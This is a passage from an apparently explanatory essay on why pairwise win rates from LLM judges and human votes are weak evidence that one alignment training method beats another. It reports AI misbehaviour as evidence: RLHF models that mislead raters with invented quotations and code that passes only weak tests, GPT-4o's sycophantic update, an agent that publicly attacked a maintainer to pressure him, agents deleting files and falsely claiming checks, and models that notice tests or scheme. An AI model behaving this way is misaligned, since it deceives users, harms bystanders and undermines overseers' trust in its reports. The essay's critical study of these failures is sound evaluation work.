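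A very strong comparison model also makes the other models hard to rank, because it beats them all on many prompts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the fixed comparison model on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts provided little information about how the others compared. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible matches. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom, did about as badly at 0.83, while the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B reached 0.96. The choice of comparison model affected agreement with Arena's ranking about as much as the choice of judge.

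Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts a benchmark would need to distinguish two models when one wins 55% of the prompts on which their results differ. With o3 as the opponent, the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as Arena-Hard has. They recommend an opponent about as strong as the models being tested, so the obvious choice for N's model is B's.

### Noise or a conflict between qualities

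One can interpret a cycle as judge noise that a better procedure should remove. If three answers are almost equally good, each verdict is close to a coin toss, so about a quarter of such trios will form cycles. Brocai and Becker point out that these errors do little damage to a ranking, because mistakes about close pairs tend to average out. In their data, which had only 12 points, a judge's consistency on widely separated pairs predicted the accuracy of its ranking far better than its overall rate of contradictions did.

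Huang, Sun and Yang likewise treated cycles as a fault when they filtered their comparison graphs, and found that graphs with more short cycles gave rankings further from Arena's. But their filter only detects cycles within a single prompt, so it would remove nothing from the example of A, B and C, where every prompt has a consistent order.

That example supports the other interpretation, that a cycle can reflect a real conflict between qualities. One answer may be more accurate, another more cautious and a third easier to follow, and a judge may weigh these qualities differently from pair to pair. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) attribute cycles both to inconsistent judgments on one criterion and to merging several criteria into one verdict. When they had the judge assess each criterion separately, contradictions became less common but did not disappear, which suggests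 that both matter.

Chawla and colleagues found that noise around a single ranking could not explain the choices of seven open-weight models, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. The models had to decide, for example, which joke was funnier or whom a runaway car should hit. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted their choices better. Explaining some models' answers about the half-lives of isotopes also took several rankings, even though only one ranking is correct. A stable cycle can therefore come from persistent confusion and is not necessarily evidence of competing values.

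A team that finds a cycle can investigate it in three steps:

1. Repeat the comparisons in both orders. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show that cycles within a run and changes between runs are separate problems, since a judge can produce the same cycle every time. If the cycle disappears on repetition, it was probably noise.
2. Fit a Bradley–Terry model, simulate many sets of verdicts from it with the same sample sizes, and count how often they are as cyclic as the real ones. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* used this test on the Arena votes. In the example of A, B and C, 500 prompts would put each win rate about eight standard errors above 50%, so noise could not explain the cycle. Three win rates of 51% would be a different matter.
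3. Split the results by kind of prompt, and have the judge assess accuracy, caution and clarity separately. If the cycle disappears within each group or criterion, it came from combining them, and the team should report the separate results. If it remains, the judge may have a consistent bias, which people can check by judging some of the same answers.

### Claims that need a direct comparison

Claiming that N's model beats B's requires comparing the two directly. Deciding whether to replace a model already in use also requires a direct comparison with that model, because the alternative is to keep it, not to use GPT-4. Claiming that a model is the best of several requires comparing it with each of the others.

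Comparing two models against the same opponent is enough to support a narrower claim, such as "N's model wins more often than B's against GPT-4". Qu and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval 2 support such a claim, with length-controlled win rates of 22.7% for the new model and 19.2% for the DPO model. If we treat these as ordinary win rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that the new model would beat the DPO model about 55% of the time, but only a direct comparison could confirm this.

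Cost is seldom a good reason to avoid direct matches in a paper about one training method. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that comparing three models with one another takes three matches, the same number as comparing each with an outside model. A round-robin may be too expensive for a long leaderboard. The organisers can instead use SWIM or choose an opponent of medium strength, then repeat part of the ranking with a different opponent to see which positions change.

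## Whether a higher win rate means better alignment

Suppose the team behind N has now done everything right. It has compared N's model directly with B's on enough prompts of the right kinds and corrected for the judge's errors, and N's model still wins 54% of the time, with an interval well clear of 50%. To write in the abstract that N aligns models better than B, the team needs an argument, which usually goes like this:

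1. Judges prefer the responses of N's model to those of B's.
2. Judges' preferences track what people want from a model.
3. Doing what people want is what alignment means.
4. So N's model is better aligned than B's.

The experiment supports only step 1, and papers tend to leave steps 2 and 3 unstated. Step 2 requires judges' preferences to track what people want in the particular respects in which N's answers differ from B's. Judges who reliably prefer a good assistant to a terrible one could still choose between two good ones by their tone.

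The team might conclude only that the win is some evidence of better alignment. The strength of that evidence depends on how often methods win without improving alignment. As an invented example, suppose 80% of the methods that improve alignment beat their baseline, but so do 50% of those that don't, because they teach the model a more appealing style. A win then multiplies the odds that the method improves alignment by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so a reader who had put the chance at 30% should raise it to 41%. If style alone almost never produced a win, the same result would be much stronger evidence.

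### What the theorem about win rates proves

The best theoretical case for win rates comes from *Preference learning made easy*, in which Lily Zhang and Rajesh Ranganath prove that a form of win rate is the only evaluation "grounded" in preference data. Their setting has a distribution of prompts, two sources of responses, and a probability, for any prompt and pair of responses, that the judge prefers one to the other. An evaluation is grounded if it meets two conditions:

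- **Preference consistency.** If there is only one prompt, one possible response from the model and one from the comparison model, the score must be h(p). Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's response, and h is some strictly increasing function.
- **Prevalence consistency.** If a model answers like model P 70% of the time and like model Q 30% of the time, its score must be 70% of P's score plus 30% of Q's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of comparison responses.

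It is easy to see why these conditions lead to a win rate. Any evaluation breaks down into single cases of one prompt and two responses. Preference consistency fixes the score of each case, and prevalence consistency forces the total to be their weighted average:

score = E[ h(p) ]

If h leaves p unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. But the theorem allows any increasing h, and the choice can change the winner. Suppose 60% of people prefer N's answer on nine prompts out of ten, and only 2% prefer it on the tenth. N's ordinary win rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 2% = 54.2%. If h is the log-odds, the score is

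0.9 × ln(0.60 / 0.40) + 0.1 × ln(0.02 / 0.98) = 0.365 − 0.389 = −0.024

Equal models would score zero, so B is now ahead. The log-odds are also a natural choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference in reward between two answers, so RLHF is designed to raise this version of the score. Both versions are grounded under the theorem, which provides no basis for preferring either.

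Anyone worried about dangerous behaviour might also reject prevalence consistency. It rules out every evaluation that gives extra weight to a model's worst responses, because the resulting score is not a simple average over prompts.

The larger limitation is that the theorem takes the judge's preferences as given. If the judge likes flattery, the more flattering model gets the higher score, and the win rate is still the only grounded evaluation. The proof covers only someone who has preference data and no other assumptions or measurements, although Zhang and Ranganath head their argument "Win Rate is the Only Evaluation that can Matter". N's team can also check facts, count harmful answers and watch what the model does with a computer, and the theorem has no bearing on the value of those measurements.

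A win rate is still useful to a team that has only preference data, because it is a better measure of the model than the training loss. DPO's training loss can improve while the model's win rate falls, partly because the loss depends on stored responses that the model itself may seldom give.

### Preference and accuracy on Arena

Most people want a chatbot's factual claims to be true, so accuracy is a good test of whether preferences track what people want. In July 2026 Arena compared accuracy with preferences on about 130,000 of its text battles. A program extracted each factual claim checkable on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old", but not opinions such as "the current president is doing a good job". AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena adjusted these estimates using a set of claims it had already verified. The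 response with the higher average probability won the "factuality battle", and a bigger gap counted as a stronger win.

The battles contained more than 1.3 million claims, about five per response, and 87% of them were true. If errors were independent, roughly half the responses with five claims would contain at least one false claim, so voters had plenty of errors to notice. Yet models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their vote scores. When Arena gave factuality more weight, most of the top models fell.

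The trend over time is closer to N's situation because it concerns developers trying to improve their own models. Nearly every company's preference scores had been climbing, but only OpenAI's models had also become steadily more factual. Google's newer Gemini models were more popular but less factual than the Gemini 2.5 series they replaced.

Voters may still care about truth. If the leading models are about equally accurate, other differences will decide most votes, and the correlation will be weak even if voters punish every error they see. The factuality measure also counts a wrong date in an anecdote as much as a wrong drug dose, and a model that refuses to say anything gets a perfect score. Arena gives factuality a default weight of 25% in its combined ranking so that a model cannot reach the top by refusing. Even with these faults in the measure, N's team could not use votes in place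 of checking facts.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Arena's figures don't show whether training on preferences causes the gap, but one experiment seemed to show that it can. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people whether the outputs were correct. Readers had three minutes and access to the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could check whether the outputs people approved were correct.

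| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate. On the stories, they had learned to invent quotations or choose misleading ones. Their programs passed the simple tests that people usually wrote but failed more thorough ones. Raters like these would probably have preferred the trained models in a pairwise comparison too, and a paper could have reported the result as an alignment improvement.

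*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program cut off the stories the model was questioned about after a few hundred words. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. They fixed both faults, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's had stayed near 50%.

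They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not test the new model on people. The newer model also explains part of the change, because with the faults restored, its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, although it still learned almost nothing. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing story was deliberate, because real raters also lack time to check long documents. That fairly describes many raters, but the original paper did not mention the choice.

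The two results are compatible because training for approval made the model more accurate when the reward could depend on the truth, and more convincing but no more accurate when it could not. N's team should therefore ask what its judge could check. An LLM judge that compares two summaries of a contract without seeing the contract can only reward the one that sounds more faithful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

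Chandna and colleagues accept that the danger is real and note that training on users' feedback has already misled people in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what is probably the best-documented case. In late April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

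Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the product. The results were good, and so were those of the automated tests, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

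The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, which is how most papers test a new training method.

OpenAI did not publish the win rate, so nobody outside the company can say how strongly users preferred the update. Even so, the result can't easily be blamed on unrepresentative judges, because they were real users with their own prompts, the population a win rate is supposed to represent. More votes would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion, and correcting for judge error would not have helped, because the users' preferences were the standard. A person can enjoy an answer that encourages a bad decision and regret the decision a month after the comparison.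 OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems such as deception even when users' ratings are good.

### What LLM judges penalise

LLM judges could in principle be stricter about facts than a user who has been flattered. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Style Outweighs Substance* by damaging a model's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts in four ways and measuring how much the model's score fell.

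| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that made an important error in every answer lost only 13% of its score. The comparison with sarcasm is a little unfair, because an obnoxious tone runs through the whole answer while the error affects one statement. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also a small model and may have missed many of the errors. But an error that the judge misses doesn't affect the win rate, however heavily the judge would have penalized it.

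Feuer and colleagues also asked four LLM judges to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across the models they tested, the style rating correlated at 0.999 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. Each judge gave both the style rating and the overall verdict, so a good overall impression could have raised the style rating as easily as good style could have raised the overall verdict.

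The SOS-Bench paper's broader claim is that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. It tests this with SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. In a smaller comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Arena's human votes and only 0.40 with HELM, a collection of conventional tests. This comparison is less decisive because, with so few models, the 95% interval for the 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. The study also uses knowledge as a stand-in for honesty, but a model that does well on knowledge tests can still give dishonest answers.

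These judges date from 2024, and today's would catch more factual errors. Newer judges still respond to length and formatting, as the padding and markdown tests described earlier showed. A team can easily test how well its own judge catches factual errors by inserting one into each of 50 good answers and counting how often the judge prefers the original.

### When doing what people want is the wrong aim

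Even a judge who noticed everything would report only what they wanted. Alignment researchers disagree about whether alignment means giving people what they want, and several kinds of cases suggest that it doesn't.

In the simplest case, a user votes against a model for refusing a harmful request. Someone asks for help writing messages that will trick an elderly relative into sending money. B's model refuses, N's model writes them, and the user votes for N. If 20 of N's 240 wins came from requests like this, scoring them as losses would leave the two models level at 220 wins each. A cautious LLM judge may make the opposite mistake and reward a model for refusing harmless requests, so the team has to read the refusals to know which way they moved the result.

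An AI may harm other people by doing something that the user likes or never sees. Anthropic describes an autonomous AI agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code, to pressure him into changing the decision. If a judge had compared this agent's code with another agent's, the maintainer would have had no vote, and neither response would have included the attack.

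People also want different things. A 54% win rate could mean that everyone slightly prefers N's model, or that 60% of users prefer it nine times out of ten and the other 40% never do. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default "can't capture every preference". Averaging over users settles such conflicts by majority, which is one possible answer to a political question and needs to be justified.

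Finally, a model might behave well only when it is being watched, as it is in a pairwise comparison. If two models respond equally well in the test, their win rate is 50%, even if one of them would sabotage its user's work when unobserved. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models sometimes consider whether they are being tested. They raised the possibility much less often in a more realistic simulation that AISI built, in which a model works as a coding agent inside an AI company. A typical set of 500 short chat prompts is not designed to be that realistic.

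*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) generalizes from problems like these. It argues that preferences leave out too much to represent human values, and that the usual theory of rational choice doesn't address which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. We judge doctors in a similar way, so a doctor who prescribes whatever patients ask for may be popular but still bad at the job.

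A defender of preferences can reply that standards have authority only if people endorse them, so alignment still depends on preferences about which standards to follow. The relative in the fraud example and the maintainer also have preferences. Perhaps alignment means doing what everyone affected would want if they were well informed and had time to reflect.

That reply may well work as a definition of alignment, but it weakens the rest of the argument. The more information and reflection "what people want" includes, the less likely a stranger's choice between two answers is to match it. If the phrase means only what the user picks on the spot, a win rate measures it well, but the definition of alignment is then wrong for the cases above. Inferring alignment from a win rate requires a single meaning of "what people want" that defines alignment correctly and that a win rate can measure.

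### Failures too rare for a win rate

Even a perfect judge of alignment would learn little about rare disasters from an ordinary prompt set. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand responses, the probability that 500 prompts include no example is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61

The team would see none of these failures 61% of the time. It would need about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A service that handled a million requests a day would produce about a thousand of them in that time.

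When a failure does appear in the evaluation, the model loses one comparison. On 500 prompts, changing a win to a loss lowers the win rate by 0.2 percentage points, whether the losing answer was dull or lethal, because a win rate counts losses without measuring their severity.

Suppose N's model fails once in 1,000 responses and B's once in 10,000, and the two are otherwise equal. N's model is ten times as dangerous, yet its win rate is 49.955%, because almost all the comparisons are between ordinary answers. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a team would need about 13 million comparisons to distinguish that win rate from 50% with 90% power. Counting failures directly would take only about 14,000 responses from each model.

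Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, looks for failures directly. It covers 27 models in 90,000 real sessions in which an AI agent worked on a user's task. The failures it found include deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that were never performed. If the sessions were evenly divided, each model had about 3,300, enough for a 96% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in a thousand sessions. If two models both delete a user's files, a failure count lowers both models' scores, while a pairwise comparison only records a tie.

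GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Newer models also tend to win more votes, so preference and good behaviour may often improve together. This mildly supports using win rates, but almost everything about the models has improved over the same period. A more informative test would be whether, within a generation, models with higher win rates delete fewer files.

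Another way to find rare failures is to choose situations that provoke them. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, describes a ranking of agent safety that Arena published in December 2026. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. If those were all the dangerous requests in the conversations, a random sample of 500 conversations would contain about two. Arena gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet connection, and another AI model judged whether the models had helped.

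On average the models complied in 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts, the average model complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests, so trying each request only once would have missed nearly half of them. MiniMax complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests, compared with the roughly 95% expected if its failures had occurred at random. Its failures were concentrated on certain requests, so a team gains more from varying the requests than from repeating them.

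In 29.5% of cases in the test, a model took some action before eventually refusing. A judge who compared only the final messages would miss the action and credit the model with a refusal.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) covers more kinds of misconduct, with 904 scenarios that human raters checked for realism. The scenarios test honesty, safety, manipulation and robustness, as well as corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction) and scheming (whether it secretly pursues aims of its own). They put the model under pressure through conflicting instructions, simulated tools and demands that escalate over several turns. The results can show which of two training methods produces a model that gives in to pressure more easily, but not how often a model fails in normal use, where it seldom faces so much pressure.

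### Asking the judge about a stated value

A defender of win rates might accept all this and reply that if asking "which response is better?" rewards charm, the team can instead ask "which response is more honest?" Pan and colleagues did something similar when they asked which answer put more emphasis on a named value.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea furthest. It takes a list of principles, called a constitution, and ranks models by how well they follow it. The constitutions covered universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology. Eight models answered questions from Reddit without being told what the test was about, then judged one another's answers against the constitution. Each judge saw the two answers in both orders and commented on both before choosing. If its choices in the two orders contradicted each other, the result counted as a tie. Each ranking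 used about 30,000 comparisons on 1,000 questions.

The method then gives more weight to the judges that score well themselves. It first estimates how much each judge i favours each model j, as a share T_ij, so that each judge's shares add up to 1. The final scores t solve

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

A model's score is the average of the shares it receives, weighted by the scores of the judges that gave them. This assumes that models that follow the principles better are also better judges of them. Chang and colleagues concede that this may hold for kindness but fail for plain speaking.

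When the assumption fails, EigenBench's weights can amplify the majority's mistake. Suppose the principle is honesty, and models P and Q both rate confident flattery as honest while model R does not. P and Q each give 45% of their support to P, 45% to Q and 10% to R. R gives 20% to each of them and 60% to itself. A plain average would give R a score of (10 + 10 + 60) / 3 = 27%. With EigenBench's weights, R's score satisfies t_R = 0.1 × (1 − t_R) + 0.6 × t_R, which gives 20%. Shared mistakes are a realistic possibility, since LLM judges from different companies often disagree with the same human votes.

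The method's verdicts closely matched those of human judges, and it recovered models' ranking on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, without using the answers. The GPQA result is encouraging for honesty because it suggests that a panel of models can sometimes detect which model is right.

But a stated criterion mainly defines what a win is supposed to mean. The judge must still be able to detect that quality in the answer, and honesty is harder to detect than kindness. To know whether a model lied about having tested some code, for example, someone has to check what the model did. Chang and colleagues also state that EigenBench measures average behaviour and doesn't cover rare catastrophes or models that scheme against their own training.

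In one of their experiments, they gave five models each of five personas, such as a utilitarian or a Taoist, through a short instruction at the start. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. If a few sentences of instruction can change a model's apparent values that much, N's team should test both models under several instructions, including the ones real customers would write, before it attributes a higher honesty score to the training method.

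## What would justify calling one training method better

The claim that N aligns models better than B is about two training methods, but N's 54% win rate comes from comparing only one model from each. Each training run uses one random seed, which determines details such as the order of the training examples, and one set of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate. With another seed or another setting, the same method produces a different model with a different win rate.

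Researchers who read a paper about a training method need to know whether it would work again, because they usually want to use it on their own data and models. A company deciding which of two finished models to release doesn't need to know this, because it will release one of those exact models.

### Three training runs

Suppose the team trains a model with N three times, changing only the seed, and the three models win 51%, 54% and 57% of comparisons with B's model. The average is 54%, the standard deviation is 3 points, and the standard error of the average is 3 / √3 = 1.73. Three results give only a rough idea of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval needs a multiplier of 4.30 (from the t distribution) instead of the usual 1.96:

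54 ± 4.30 × 1.73 = 46.5% to 61.5%

All three models beat B's, but the data are still compatible with a method that loses on average. The calculation doesn't use the number of prompts, so with 50,000 prompts per run, the team would know almost exactly how good these three models were, but the interval for the method would be the same. More runs would narrow that interval. Five runs with the same average and standard deviation would give 50.3% to 57.7%.

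This interval also treats B's model as fixed, although B's single run may have been unlucky. The team should train B several times too, and compare models that share a seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on training models to describe internal activity in words, did this with five seeds, subtracting the score before DPO from the score after DPO within each seed. The variation in the gain between seeds was much smaller than the gain itself.

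Other studies disagree about how much runs vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed, and found variation about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote. At that ratio, the standard error of N's 54% would be about 4.7 points instead of 2.1. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran five training sequences with three seeds each. Its measure of agreement with Democratic positions varied less between seeds after DPO than after SFT. N's team therefore has to measure the variation for its own method.

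Repeating a run with a different seed helps only if the seed changes the training. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, at first got exactly the same accuracy from DPO with three different seeds. The code had not passed the seed to the program that shuffles the training data, so Li had trained the same model three times. After Li fixed this, two DPO runs of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4% on school maths problems. Other papers that report almost no variation between seeds may have the same bug.

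### Equal tuning

N could also win because its developers tuned it more carefully. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice of searching many settings for a new method and comparing the best result with a baseline at its default settings. Giving both methods identical settings isn't fair either. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a popular variant of DPO, reports that the best learning rate differs between methods and greatly affects the results.

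*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski et al., 2026) measured how much the settings matter by training a 4-billion-parameter model with 16 combinations of the learning rate and β, which controls how far DPO moves the model from its starting point. The best and worst results were 295 Elo points apart, equivalent to an 84.5% win rate. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. N's 28-point lead over B is less than a tenth of the 295-point range, so slightly poor settings for B could explain all of it. Copying B's published settings would not fix this, because the best settings changed with the size of the model and the training data.

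Once every method gets similar tuning, most published gaps shrink or disappear. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) compares eight methods that, like DPO, train directly on preference data. It starts each method from an SFT model and tries at least six values of β and four learning rates. Two methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no β. Adding and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 points, far more than the gaps papers on new methods usually report.

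With that tuning, seven of the eight methods won 90–93% of comparisons with reference summaries, and ASFT won 87%. On Arena-Hard, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO scored highest at 21.5% and DPO scored 19.0%, but their intervals overlapped.

The one difference that held up is that methods that train on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores did better than methods that push each score up or down separately. On Arena-Hard, the four methods in the first group, including DPO and SimPO, scored 19.0–21.5%, and the four in the second scored 13.5–17.3%. If the grouping made no difference, the first group would take the top four places only once in 70 times (p = 0.014). The same split appeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but results were mixed for a 3-billion-parameter model. The published intervals cover sampling error but not variation between seeds.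 However, on AlpacaEval 2 the split also held for the average of each method's three best settings, so one lucky run probably doesn't explain it.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi et al., 2025) compared 17 methods with the same tuning budget, over more than 3,500 training runs. It found a group of top methods, including DPO, but no single winner. Its evaluation was unlikely to find one, because it used 200 prompts per comparison and a judge that was right 70% of the time. If that judge's errors are equally common in both directions, a true win rate of 60% looks like 54%, and a test on 200 prompts would detect a difference from 50% only about 20% of the time.

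Li compared DPO with 19 variants, using each method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with five random seeds. After correction for multiple tests, no variant was significantly better than DPO at school maths, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. But this doesn't show that the other variants are equal to DPO. The best, ORPO, was 4.1 points ahead, and a variant whose scores varied as much as DPO's between seeds would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significantly better. Li also used each variant's default settings. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five seeds finished training with identical losses, which is hard to reconcile with the differences in accuracy Li reports between those seeds.

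Li's results across model sizes are a better reason for caution. Among five methods that learn from fixed data, SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, although the larger models effectively had one run each. If N's team tests only one model size, it should state that size in its claim.

The comparison must also use the same training data for both methods. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, although the training method stayed the same.

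### Picking the best of several variants

Even fair tuning makes the winning variant look better than it is. Suppose the team tries ten equally good variants of N and measures each win rate independently, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The team will pick the variant with the luckiest result, which is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 3.2 points, too high. If all ten variants were as good as B, the chosen variant's measured win rate would average about 53.2%, with a 25% chance of being 54% or more.

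The overestimate grows slowly with the number of variants, from 1.2 points for two to 4.7 for 50. It is smaller when the team tests every variant on the same prompts, because some of the error is then common to all of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the variants' errors, the 3.2-point overestimate falls to 2.3.

To remove selection bias, the team can pick its best variant using one set of 500 prompts and test that variant once on a fresh set of 500. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. The team must report the second result even if it is disappointing, because going back for the second-best variant would start the selection again. The team must also decide when to stop training and how to word the judge's instructions before using the fresh set.

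### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

Selective reporting of scores caused a public argument about Chatbot Arena in 2025. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They simulated the effect by drawing scores at random around an average of 1200 and recording the highest. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

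Arena, then called LMArena, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that the simulated gain depends entirely on how widely the scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this figure. With 3,000 votes near an even split, the standard error is about 6 Elo points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

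The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, separates luck from real differences between versions, and treats choosing a version that really is better as part of a benchmark's job, not an error. Singh and colleagues' test on the live site is consistent with this distinction. They submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who could hide the lower score would still benefit from it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and part of that gap may be real.

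Arena's defence works for ranking models, but not for comparing methods. If N's developers tested 27 versions and B's developers tested one, N's best version might really be better than B's model, but the extra testing could be the reason. B might have done just as well with 27 attempts.

LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived after the release if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. If Arena averages the new votes with 3,000 earlier ones, about 60% of the selection bias remains, whereas a score from the new votes alone would have none. New votes also can't show whether voters prefer the right things. According to The Decoder, Arena said that if private testing helps developers to suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive for alignment depends on what the preferred version does to get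 the votes.

### Why no single threshold works

A single win-rate threshold for calling a method better would be convenient. The table tests four candidates, using results from earlier sections where possible.

| Threshold | What can wrongly pass | What can wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | A model no better than its rival, about half the time | A model with a true win rate of 52%, about one time in six on 500 prompts |
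| Significantly above 50% | A win rate of 50.2% in a million comparisons | A true win rate of 54%, about half the time on 500 prompts |
| At least 55% | A model no better than its rival, 18% of the time on 100 prompts | A precisely measured 54% that costs nothing to obtain |
| At least 60% | GPT-4 Turbo told to be verbose, which won 64% against its ordinary answers | DPO against PPO, at 58% with human judges |

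Significance also depends on the judge. In Han and Kim's study, human votes clearly favored one model in some pairs. On those pairs, half of the significant results with GPT-6 Luna as judge contradicted the votes, as did 2 of the 17 with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge.

Raising the threshold to 60% reduces false alarms from noise, but it does little about bias, since markdown alone produced win rates above 80% with three LLM judges. It would also reject most real improvements, because new methods usually make small differences.

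### A rule for win rates

A better rule deals separately with noise, the size of the improvement and the judge's bias:

lower end of the interval > 50% + smallest difference that matters + allowance for judge bias

The team should set the last two numbers before it sees any results. To support a claim about a training method, the interval has to include variation between training runs.

The smallest difference that matters is the smallest improvement that would change a decision. It depends on the resources the method requires. If N needs twice as much computing power as B, a 2-point improvement may not be worth having, but if N needs no extra resources, even a 1-point improvement might be.

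The allowance covers any bias towards N that the team has not corrected. In the earlier calibration example, the LLM judge gave N a win rate 5 points higher than people did on the same 200 pairs, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 11 points. A cautious allowance for uncorrected verdicts would therefore be 11 points, and N would almost never pass. The team would do better to correct the win rate and include the correction's uncertainty in the interval. The allowance then only has to cover what the calibration set could have missed, so it might be 1 point, though it should seldom be zero. Fiedler warns that close comparisons remain fragile even when the judge's error rates look similar for both models, because a small leftover bias can decide which one appears to win.

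With 2 points for the smallest difference that matters and 1 for bias, the lower end of the interval must be above 53%. If N's true win rate were 57%, the team would need about 1,640 comparisons for a 90% chance of passing, before allowing for judge correction or variation between runs. If it were 54%, the team would need about 26,300. The rule deliberately makes small improvements hard to establish, because a small bias could produce the same result.

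### Limits on safety and honesty losses

A method could pass this rule and still make models less honest. The standard therefore also requires each safety and honesty measure to stay within its non-inferiority margin, the largest deterioration the team will accept. Drug trials use such margins when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the old one and only has to be almost as effective.

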